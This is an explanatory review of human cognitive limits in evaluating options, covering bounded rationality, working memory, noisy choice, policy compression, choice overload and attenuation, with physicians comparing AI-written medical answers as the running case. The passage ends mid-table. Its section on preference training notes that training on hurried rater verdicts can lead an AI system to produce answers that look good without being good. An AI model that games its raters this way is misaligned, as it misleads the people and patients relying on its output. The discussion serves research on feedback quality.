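# Human cognitive limits in judging options and values, and how to measure them

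## What a cognitive limit is and how it enters a judgement of value

A cognitive limit is a bound on what a person can take in, remember, weigh or compute. Such limits affect judgements of value, such as which of two options is better, how much something is worth, or whether an offer is good enough to accept. They can change a person's verdict even when the person's values stay the same. Economists and psychologists have studied these limits since the 1950s, mostly to explain how people buy, save and gamble. The limits now matter to AI developers too, because they train and test their systems on the verdicts of raters, the people who judge the systems' outputs.

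### One judgement, step by step

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising American physicians to judge which of two long AI-written answers to a medical question was better. The questions came from each physician's own specialty, and the answers came from four AI systems, including one made by OpenEvidence, which ran the survey. One question was about the laboratory tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. Answer A recommended blood tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and yearly after that. Answer B recommended them every three to six months in the first year and yearly after that. Answer A listed thiamine for everyone, while answer B listed it only for patients with vomiting, poor food intake or another risk. Near its end, answer B also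 advised bone scans for patients likely to suffer fractures. The physicians compared each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and half of the submissions took about two minutes or less.

The physician first has to read the answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers so that raters had to uncover the words with the mouse as they read. Raters rarely skipped the opening of an answer, but they skipped more words as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. They often seem to have made up their minds mid-text, even though the answers averaged only 130 to 140 words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked readers' eyes through webcams and found that they spent longer on the early part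 when an answer was long. Some barely read the answer. A physician who reads answer B this way never reaches the bone scans. But skipping can be harmless. In the mouse study, raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed.

The physician also needs memory to keep answer A's schedule in mind while reading answer B and to recall what the guidelines recommend. Raters may remember little of what they read. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online raters to choose between two AI answers and then explain their choice. On one trial in five, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as if the rater had chosen it. Raters did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A few may have noticed without saying so, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the trick at some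 point. Because raters chose before the swap, the experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people give afterwards than on the choice itself.

Even a physician who has read and remembered everything must still judge whether a fuller list is worth more than a careful statement of who needs which test. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, notes that very small problems become hard when they involve a pronounced trade-off, and gives the example of choosing between a 30% chance of $120 and an 85% chance of $40. The average payoffs, $36 and $34, are easy to work out, but it is much less clear how much certainty to give up for the extra $2. Enke calls this policy uncertainty, meaning that a person can know the facts and their own aims and still not know which decision serves those aims best.

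People who are unsure how to weigh things may rely on an easily seen cue, such as length. In the physicians' ratings of accuracy, each of the four systems won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. The physicians may have used length as a shortcut, but longer answers may also contain more correct medical information. Separating these explanations would require pairs of answers that match in content but differ in length.

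Finally, the physician reports a verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The physician has to fit an impression to one of these steps, and people draw the line between "somewhat" and "much" in different places. The scale has no "I can't tell" option, so a physician who can't judge has to choose "about equal" or guess. Two physicians who rated the same pair came within one step of each other 74 to 77% of the time, which is loose agreement but better than the 52% expected if both chose at random.

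### Limits, ignorance, bias and disagreement

A physician who never learned that bypass patients can run short of copper lacks a fact, which one sentence would supply. A cognitive limit is different because it can spoil a judgement even when the person judging has the relevant fact in front of them. Missing knowledge matters a good deal when people compare answers. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by the medical AI system AMIE with answers by the human who wrote each case, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior grade, preferred the AI's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55%, and residents, who are still in training, in 67%. Differences in knowledge are the most likely reason for this pattern, though senior doctors may also want different things from an answer.

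*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between physicians and the public. Three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers that chatbot users, mostly lay people, had already judged. The three were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the original users only 60 to 64% of the time.

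Systematic bias is a tendency for errors to go in the same direction. A cognitive limit can cause either biased or random errors. A tired rater who occasionally misreads a word makes random errors, while a rater who always stops reading halfway is biased towards answers with strong openings. Averaging over many raters cancels much of the random error but doesn't reduce the bias. Bias can also arise without any shortage of attention or memory. For example, OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among physicians who had no account with it, and mere familiarity with its style could explain the difference.

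People can disagree without any of them making an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three raters who must pick the more "helpful" answer. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. They would still disagree with unlimited time and perfect memory, and each might give the same verdict every time. The paper distinguishes such cases from those where raters have no opinion and answer because the task demands it, and from those where raters build a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A single label isn't enough to tell which of these cases it came from.

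### Bounded rationality

The idea that a theory of choice should include the chooser's limits goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can calculate which action ranks highest. To choose this way, a person must attach a value to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and assign probabilities to uncertain ones. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He estimated that in chess, for example, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations.

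Simon's remedy was to treat mental capacity as one of the constraints of the problem, like a budget or a deadline. He wrote that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the chooser. He described procedures that a limited chooser could carry out. For example, someone selling a house can settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. Setting the best possible price for each day would instead require knowing the probabilities of all future offers. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

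He also dropped the requirement that everything be measured on one scale. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for the three, but can still look for a job that is acceptable on all of them. The physician judging two answers on five criteria is in a similar position.

Simon left open how good such shortcuts are. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a standard. Of all the shortcuts a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the largest value of

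expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort.

Suppose a careful reading takes ten minutes and finds the better answer 90% of the time, while a skim takes two minutes and finds it 80% of the time. Let a correct verdict be worth 100 points, and subtract 2 points for each minute of the physician's time. The careful reading then nets 90 − 20 = 70 points and the skim 80 − 4 = 76, so skimming is the better policy even though it produces twice as many errors. If a correct verdict is worth 200 points, careful reading is better, by 160 points to 156. The better policy therefore depends on who assigns the points. A rater on a flat fee may be right, by their own values, to skim even when a patient or an AI developer would gladly have paid for the other eight minutes.

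Simon's central point was that people generally don't know these costs, which might seem to count against any theory in which they strike the best balance. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to calculate the balance, because evolution and learning have already supplied a workable rule for most decisions. They write that it is "too early to know" whether the rules people use come close to the best ones. In one line of experiments, people judging which way a cloud of dots was moving gathered more evidence than the best policy required. The method also carries a risk that when a model's predictions fail, researchers may keep revising the assumed limits until the model fits. With enough freedom to do this, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal under some set of limits. The theory is better supported where researchers have measured the limits separately.

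### Noisy choice

Much of the research on limited judgement rests on a simple model of noisy choice, in which people pick the better option more often the larger its advantage, but not always. Its usual form is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(value of A − value of B))).

The left side is the probability that the person chooses A. The values are those the person would assign without error, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow them. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows, even a slight advantage in value makes the better option almost certain to be chosen. If answer A is worth one point more than answer B and β is 1, the physician picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Raising either the advantage or β to 3, with the other kept at 1, increases that to 95%. Choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference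 in value, so nobody can estimate the two separately from choices alone without first fixing the scale of one.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the noise. Ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and the two verdicts independent, a person who picks the answer they value more 80% of the time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The formula gives that 80% when β times the difference in value is about 1.4. People repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The formula predicts a gap in that direction, but the sample is too small to establish one.

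The model accounts only for random error in human judgement. If physicians favour longer answers regardless of content, anyone who fits the formula to their choices will conclude that they value length. If β differs between raters or questions, an analyst who assumes a single β will misjudge some of the values.

### Preference training

In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of an AI system's outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to these comparisons. They usually fit it using the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

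Human limits matter here because the reward model learns from the verdicts raters actually gave, not the ones they would have given with more time or a better memory. If raters stop reading halfway, the second half of an answer has little effect on its rating, even if it contains a serious mistake. Training then pushes the system towards answers with impressive openings. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the general danger that people working under time pressure make errors of judgement, developers train those errors into the system, and the system learns to produce work that "looks good" without being good. The danger grows as outputs get longer and more complex, yet the human judgements involved remain "strikingly under-examined", according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute.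 Hiring more raters reduces the scatter in their verdicts, but if most of them stop at the same place, the extra labels only reinforce the same mistake in the reward model.

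## How much people can take in and weigh at once

### Working memory

Comparing two long answers relies on working memory, which keeps a small amount of information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five words drawn from a set of 1,000. Each of those words carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people would have managed only about one word.

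Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to convert runs of binary digits into single numbers, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that chess masters recall positions through chunks that novices lack. Similarly, a specialist may remember answer A's schedule as "the usual one", while a resident has to remember three intervals and the years they apply to.

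Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that seven is too high, because people in such experiments silently rehearse the list and group its items. When experimenters prevent this, for example by having people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, adults hold about four chunks. Two long medical answers can easily differ in more than four ways. But the physician can look back at the screen, so a small working memory mostly slows the comparison, and it causes errors when the physician doesn't take the extra time.

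Psychologists still disagree about what happens when people try to remember more than four items. On one view, memory has a few fixed slots, and an item that doesn't get a slot leaves no trace. On the other, people can divide memory among any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows. To test these views, experimenters show people several coloured squares, remove them, and ask them to pick the colour of one square on a continuous colour wheel. If memory has slots, answers about a large display should be a mixture of fairly accurate ones and pure guesses. If memory is a divisible resource, all the answers should become less accurate as squares are added.

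Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck reported in 2008 that memory precision stopped falling at about three items and guessing rose after that, which favours the slot view. In the same year, Paul Bays and Masud Husain found that precision already fell between one item and two, with no break at four, which favours the shared-resource view. In 2017, Kirsten Adam, Edward Vogel and Edward Awh had people report all six colours in a display, and the answers for about half of the items looked like guesses. Defenders of the resource view reply that a very vague memory produces almost the same errors as a guess. A rater would forget some of answer A's points entirely under the slot view, but remember all of them loosely under the resource view. We can't tell from experiments on coloured squares which view is closer to the truth for paragraphs of medical advice, because how readers group that material into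 chunks depends on what they already know.

Miller also reported that people who heard one tone at a time could reliably identify only about six pitches or about five levels of loudness. They could distinguish many more when they compared two tones in succession. This is one argument for asking raters to compare two answers instead of scoring each one alone. Miller suspected that the limit on identifying tones was similar to the limit on lists only by coincidence.

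### Information throughput

Working-memory capacity is an amount, whereas information throughput is a rate. It measures how many distinctions a person can turn into behaviour each second. The calculation starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible action a, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely actions give 10. Some of this variation is noise that has nothing to do with the task, so the next step is to subtract it:

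I = H(A) − H(A | C).

C is the context, including the task and what the person has done so far. H(A | C) is an observer's remaining uncertainty about the person's actions once the observer knows that context. Subtracting it from H(A) gives I, the mutual information between the context and the actions, and dividing I by the time taken gives throughput. If a rater compares pairs in which the first answer is better half the time, a rater who is always right conveys 1 bit per comparison, one who is right 80% of the time conveys 0.28 bits, and one who guesses conveys none.

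*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses this approach to estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Its main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter that, in the next second, a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters.

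Slow fingers don't seem to explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to 4.9 bits per second.

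The estimates in Zheng and Meister's full list vary widely around the headline number, from about 5 bits per second for pressing the key that matches a light to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. They consider many of the estimates reliable to within a factor of two. That is precise enough for their purpose of contrasting human behaviour with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses gather. It is less helpful for deciding how long a rater needs, where a factor of two matters a great deal.

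Better measurement may lower some of the higher figures. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word of a conversation was, given what came before, and got about 13 bits per second for English. The earlier figure was higher because it took less account of context, which often lets a listener guess the next word. The rate may be lower still for decisions that need deliberate control, which *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* put at 3 to 4 bits per second.

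In the main published objection, a comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argued that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, which on their account carries most of a person's information. This objection narrows the claim but does not challenge it for tasks such as comparing two answers. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimates come from behaviour, so people might have a faster inner stream of plans and meanings that never shows in what they do. Zheng and Meister regard the feeling of such a stream as an illusion, but Jiang treats its size as an open empirical question.

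Throughput is a poor guide to how long a deliberate judgement should take. A rating on a five-step scale carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so ratings on five criteria carry at most 11.6. At 10 bits per second, reporting all five would take just over a second, yet half of the physicians' submissions took up to about two minutes. Nearly all of that time went on reading and weighing, which the bits in the final rating don't measure. Throughput also counts every bit equally, whether it concerns a dangerous dose or a comma. Reading speed is a more useful guide. At 28 to 45 characters a second, reading two 600-word answers once takes 2.2 to 3.6 minutes, before any weighing.

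According to this research, people deliberate about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining several at once would give them a large advantage. A physician with five criteria to check must therefore divide the available time among them, and may have none left for the last.

### Falling back on habit

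Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested how people make decisions when they have little time. They gave 30 online participants puzzles made of six patches of black and white circles arranged around a centre. Participants had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched the centre in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible colourings worked. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, participants did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they had. Some puzzles came up more often than others, so some colourings were right more often.

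With less time, participants drifted towards the colourings they chose most often overall. The researchers described this with an extended version of the noisy-choice formula:

P(choice | puzzle) = P(choice) × exp(β × value of the choice for that puzzle) / Z.

P(choice) is the person's habit, or how likely they are to make that choice before looking at the puzzle, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two equally habitual options, this becomes the ordinary noisy-choice formula. Now suppose habit favours A by two to one, but B is better by one point. The person picks B 91% of the time at β = 3, 58% at β = 1 and 39% at β = 0.25, so at the lowest β they usually pick the worse option.

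In the experiment, β rose roughly with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the time limit added about the same amount to β. The formula with habit fitted the choices better than the one without it, with an average error of 0.035 bits compared with 0.050. The habits were partly sensible, since they favoured the colouring that was most often correct, but participants also overused all-black and all-white colourings. They had also learned less general skill than one might expect, as they showed no clear preference for the right answer on a puzzle that was the most common one with its colours reversed.

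An analyst who infers values from hurried choices at a single time limit can't tell a habit of choosing A from a higher value for A, because both produce exactly the same choices. The analyst can distinguish them only by varying the time limit, because habit loses influence as β rises. For example, a preference for longer answers could be a habit that raters learned because longer answers have usually been better. Giving some raters more time would help reveal such a habit, provided they use the extra time. However, the puzzles had correct answers that participants could learn, and habits in judging open-ended text may not weaken as predictably.

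Work on policy compression develops the same idea. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions:

policy complexity = H(action) − H(action | situation).

Suppose a doctor sees four equally common illnesses, each with its own best drug. If the doctor always matches the drug to the illness, the policy has a complexity of 2 bits. If the doctor sorts patients into two equal groups and gives each group a different drug, the complexity is 1 bit, and if everyone gets the same drug, it is zero. Policy complexity is measured in bits per choice, unlike throughput, which is measured in bits per second. Ortega and Stocker calculated policy complexity for their puzzles, and perfect performance on the practised ones would have required about 1.8 bits.

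In this theory, people can use only a limited number of such bits and give up some reward to stay within the limit. The best policy under this limit has the same form as Ortega and Stocker's formula, so the theory predicts a pull towards actions that are common across situations. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman found this pull in a set of learning tasks in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (2024). The pull was stronger when people had more to remember and when they had less time. But people don't seem to compress their policies perfectly. In an earlier comparison, Gershman and Lai found that people with and without schizophrenia both earned less reward than the best policy of the same complexity would have.

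Nobody can calculate the full complexity of a rater's policy, because that would require listing every situation that a rater of AI answers might face. But a developer could measure part of it by planting an error in half of the answers. The mutual information between the error's presence and the rater's verdict would show how closely raters track errors of that kind.

### Many options

A larger menu need not take much longer to use if the right choice is obvious. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched a light, and varied the number of lights. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the result, now known as Hick's law, that reaction time rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices. Going from 6 options to 24 adds 2 bits, which takes an extra 0.4 seconds at the 5 bits per second typical of such tasks. But people in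 Hick's experiment could see from the light which key was right. Someone choosing a jam has to work out which one they would like best, and each extra jam is another one to evaluate.

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper compared these two menu sizes in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop and offered either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display drew 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%. Of those who stopped, only 3% bought jam after seeing the larger display, compared with 30% after seeing the smaller one. As a share of everyone who walked past, about 2% bought jam with the larger display and 12% with the smaller one, so the difference can't be fully explained by the extra people the larger display may have attracted who were just curious.

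The result became the best-known example of choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. Later experiments often failed to find this effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, and found an average effect close to zero. The results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

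Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in a 2015 meta-analysis covering about 7,000 participants. They found more overload when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, and when people were unsure what they wanted. Overload also depended on whether people intended to choose or only to browse. This pattern is consistent with people having a limited capacity to evaluate options. Someone who already wants apricot jam benefits from a large display because it is more likely to include apricot, and they don't have to evaluate the other jams. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself. Most preference training shows raters only two answers at a time, but judging each one may involve a dozen separate considerations.

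### Many considerations

When a choice involves many features, people often ignore some of them completely. Enke reviews several examples. In one study, seaweed farmers overlooked a feature of their planting that greatly affected their harvest, even though they had data on it. They did better once researchers pointed it out. In experiments on probability, people often have to combine how common something is with how strongly a piece of evidence points to it. Some do, but others report only one of the two numbers.

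People who weigh every consideration, but imprecisely, give answers that scatter around a central value. When people instead ignore some considerations, their answers form clusters, one for each simplified version of the problem. The average rating may then fall between clusters and describe no rater's view, and it depends on how many raters happened to ignore each consideration.

Enke groups the ways people simplify decisions into five strategies:

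| Strategy | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Settle for a rough answer, which often responds too weakly to the facts (attenuation) | Doctors order too many tests for low-risk patients and too few for high-risk ones |
| Compare | Judge one feature at a time against another option or a reference point | Interviewers rate a candidate lower after seeing a strong one |
| Leave things out | Use only what stands out, comes to mind or seems important | Farmers overlook a feature that affects their harvest |
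| Solve a related problem | Treat the situation like a familiar one | Shoppers keep buying a product out of habit |
| Shy away | Avoid or mark down what they can't properly evaluate | People put a lower value on lotteries with many possible payouts |

People don't always choose these strategies deliberately. A rater may decide to settle for a rough answer, but has little control over which sentence catches their eye. The strategies can also reinforce each other. A person comparing two lotteries could work out the overall value of each and compare the totals, or compare the prizes, then the chances, and combine the results. An eye-tracking study that Enke cites found that people moved towards comparing feature by feature as the lotteries became more complex. They still have to weigh the prizes against the odds afterwards. Difficult trade-offs can also make judgements less stable. People choosing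 which of two patients should receive a kidney repeat their choices less reliably when the pair involves more trade-offs.

The list organises a large body of findings, but it doesn't predict which strategy someone will use. Enke acknowledges that no single model combines all five. Many experiments link attenuation to difficulty in processing information, but fewer link comparison to it. Economists had relatively little direct evidence on shying away from complexity when Enke wrote the review in 2024.

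### Undervaluing what is hard to understand

*Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for that last strategy, from three experiments with 2,245 participants. In the first, participants put a dollar value on bets that paid $30 if a computer drew a purple ball from a bag. In the simple bet, half the balls were purple and half green. In the complex bet, participants had to work out the chance of purple from several pieces of information, and the correct answer was again 50%. A second complex bet used the same information with the colours swapped.

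The pair of complex bets let the researchers rule out that participants valued a complex bet less because they wrongly thought purple was unlikely. Anyone who thinks purple has a 30% chance in one bet should think it has a 70% chance in the other, so whatever they believe, at least one of the two should seem as good as the simple bet. Participants valued the complex bets at $12.70 on average and the simple one at $14.30. Just over half gave the complex bets a lower average value than the simple one, 27% gave them the same value and 19% a higher one. Even among those who correctly reported a 50% chance for both complex bets, 40% valued them less than the simple bet.

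The researchers then gave other participants a version that needed the same arithmetic but made the steps obvious. Participants' average uncertainty about their calculation fell from 35% to 15%, and the gap in value disappeared. This suggests that people undervalued the bets mainly because they found it hard to see how to solve the problem, rather than because of the arithmetic itself. Undervaluing was strongest among people who were both unsure of their calculation and averse to ambiguity, meaning they disliked betting on a bag whose mix of colours they didn't know. The main results cover only the 69% of participants who passed a comprehension quiz at the first attempt, but the results for the full sample were similar.

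The other two experiments found the same tendency in different tasks. When participants judged which of two circles contained more dots, those with less confidence valued their preferred bet about $1 below a simple 50/50 bet. They valued a lottery with several stages $2.60 less than a one-stage lottery with the same 50% chance of winning.

This caution only lowers the value people give an option, whereas attenuation pulls a judgement towards some middle value and so can make an option look either better or worse than it is. De Clippel and colleagues found both effects in data from an earlier experiment on lotteries. Moving from no uncertainty to complete uncertainty lowered the value people gave a lottery by about 27%, in addition to any attenuation.

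If raters are equally cautious about AI answers, they may prefer a simpler answer to a correct but intricate one, and training would then discourage detail that patients need. Bets on coloured balls can't show whether this happens. The physicians tended to prefer longer answers, which suggests otherwise, though a long answer isn't necessarily hard to follow. A direct test would give raters two versions of the same correct answer, one with its reasoning laid out plainly and one without, and pair each with the same simpler answer.

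## How precisely people sense what something is worth

Economists explain attenuation, the pull of judgements towards a middle value, with a simple model borrowed from the study of perception. In the model, people don't know exactly which decision would best serve their aims. They form a rough impression of it, then combine that impression with a guess they could have made before seeing the problem.

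### A noisy signal and a default

Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, model a decision in three steps. Suppose a donor is deciding how much to give to projects that treat sick children. By the donor's own values, the best gift is $10 to a small project and $50 to a large one, but the donor doesn't know these figures. Thinking about a project gives the donor a signal of the best gift, which is right on average but too high or too low on any one occasion. These random errors are the cognitive noise. The donor also has a default, say $20, which would seem a sensible gift before hearing anything about the project. The donor then gives an amount between the signal and the default. On average,

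gift = λ × best gift + (1 − λ) × default,

where the weight on the signal is

λ = default variance / (default variance + noise variance).

The default variance is how widely the donor expects best gifts to vary around $20. The noise variance is how widely the signal varies around the best gift. If the two are equal, λ is one half, and the donor gives $15 to the small project and $35 to the large one on average. The gap between the gifts shrinks from $40 to $20, so the donor responds half as strongly to project size as they should by their own values. If the noise variance is three times the default variance, λ falls to a quarter and the average gifts become $17.50 and $27.50.

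Someone with a noisy signal, like this donor, makes smaller errors overall by accepting a bias towards the default. Suppose both variances are 100. A donor who always gives what the signal suggests has an average squared error of 100 relative to the best gift, while one who goes halfway to the default has an average squared error of 50.

In the noisy-choice formula, errors scatter people's choices but don't change the underlying values. Here the noise also shifts the average. A thousand such donors would still give $15 and $35 on average, so a larger sample doesn't recover the $10 and $50 they would have given without noise. An analyst also can't detect the problem from average gifts alone, because a donor with no noise who cares half as much about a project's size could give the same amounts. Distinguishing the two explanations requires independent evidence about the noise.

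The model's predictions depend heavily on the default, but the model doesn't explain where the default comes from. Enke and colleagues offer the formula as a summary of several rules of thumb that have similar results, such as starting from a familiar number and adjusting it too little. They don't claim that people do this calculation in their heads.

Noise can vary between problems. For example, it is easy to decide how much to give to a project that treats no one. Enke and colleagues call such cases simple points, and the model predicts that people respond strongly near them and more weakly further away, where the problem is harder. Economists had long called this pattern diminishing sensitivity and had often treated it as a matter of taste.

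### Roots in the study of perception

The model comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities. Weber's law, one of the field's oldest findings, says that the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the quantity. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 needs a difference of about 50 grams when the weights are around a kilogram. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) reviews evidence that how easily people tell two written numbers apart also depends on their ratio, so 2 and 4 are easier to tell apart than 8 and 10.

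*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) uses this idea to explain why people turn down small bets that favour them. The standard explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this can't account for caution over small sums. If it were the reason someone refused an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning any amount, however large.

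Khaw and colleagues assume instead that people perceive amounts of money with noise, on a scale where equal ratios feel like equal steps, and pull each amount towards a default. A person offered either a sure sum or a chance p of a larger prize is then indifferent when

prize / sure sum = (1/p)^(1/λ).

With no noise, λ is 1, and an even chance of $20 is worth exactly $10. When λ is 0.8, the person perceives $20 as only about 1.74 times as much as $10, so the prize has to reach $23.80 before they will give up a sure $10 for an even chance of winning it. They therefore look averse to risk, even though every dollar is worth the same to them.

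Researchers using any model of this kind could assume whatever amount of noise fits the choices. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) partly answer this worry in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, reporting that the noise needed to explain how people value lotteries is consistent with the errors people make when judging numbers and probabilities in other settings.

A second idea from perception, the theory of efficient coding, holds that a brain with limited capacity is most precise about the values it meets most often. A wine merchant who mostly handles $15 bottles should judge their value more precisely than that of $200 bottles. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* explains that researchers first applied the theory to the early stages of the senses, and only later to more abstract judgements such as value. Polania, Woodford and Ruff (2019) found that a single model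 of efficient coding could account for the variability in people's value ratings, their choices and their confidence.

If efficient coding is right, changing the values people are used to should change how well they judge them. Frydman and Jin tested this in two preregistered experiments by varying the payoffs people saw while choosing between lotteries and sure sums. People's choices followed payoffs more closely when those payoffs came from a range they had seen often. They were also faster and more accurate at saying which of two numbers was larger when the numbers came from a familiar range. When large payoffs became more common, people took more risks.

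Precision also depends on the task and on how much people have to remember. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people's errors grew less than proportionally with the range of numbers they expected, and the rate of growth differed between two tasks. In *Fidelity of the representation of value in decision-making*, people learned the reward attached to each of several actions, and reproduced the rewards more exactly when they had six to remember than when they had seven. The weight λ can therefore change from one situation to another for the same person. If the results on number ranges carry over to text, a rater would notice a given difference in quality more easily in a batch of answers of similar quality than in a batch that runs from terrible to excellent.

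### Cognitive uncertainty

Nobody can observe the noise directly, but people often have some sense of it. Enke and Graeber (2023) ask about it with a single question in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. After saying that a lottery ticket is worth $8 to them, people report, as a percentage, how certain they are that its true value to them lies within a narrow window around $8. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that percentage. It concerns the decision rather than the outcome, so someone can be sure that $8 is the right price for them without knowing whether the ticket will win.

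Enke and Graeber asked more than 3,000 people this kind of question after they had valued lotteries, judged probabilities or forecast economic figures. People reported some uncertainty in more than 80% of the lottery decisions and more than 90% of the probability judgements. Those who reported more uncertainty also varied more in their answers when they faced the same problem again, as the model predicts if the question measures noise.

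The lottery results bear on probability weighting, the tendency to pay too much for a small chance of a prize and too little for a large chance, as if all probabilities were closer to the middle than they are. Many economists had modeled this as part of people's attitudes to risk. Enke and Graeber found that it was much stronger when people were uncertain. When people reported no uncertainty, the median decision showed almost none of it.

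This is only a correlation, since people who are unsure may differ in other ways. So Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder without changing the right answer, for example by replacing a probability with an algebraic expression equal to it. People became more uncertain and their answers moved closer to the middle, which shows that difficulty itself weakens responses. The experiment doesn't show whether the noise does this directly or whether people hold back because they know they may be wrong. Stated confidence is also only a rough measure of difficulty.

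### Attenuation across 30 experiments

Most of this evidence concerned gambling and probability. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke and colleagues looked for the same pattern across economics. They ran 31 online experiments with 8,199 participants, who made 88,829 decisions. Each participant usually made 11 decisions of one kind, such as how much to save, while one relevant number, such as the interest rate, changed between rounds. After each decision, participants stated how uncertain they were. Thirty of the experiments were the main ones, and the other tested a case where the pattern should disappear.

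In 28 of the 30, or 93%, people responded less to the changing number when they were more uncertain. The link was statistically significant in 26, if one includes two that passed only the lenient 10% threshold. The other two experiments showed very small differences in the opposite direction. On average, people's responses were 33% weaker at 50% uncertainty than at zero. The size of the drop varied a great deal, as these examples, calculated from the estimates of Enke and colleagues, show:

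| Decision | What changed between rounds | Drop in response from 0% to 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How many small tasks to do for pay | Pay per task | 87% |
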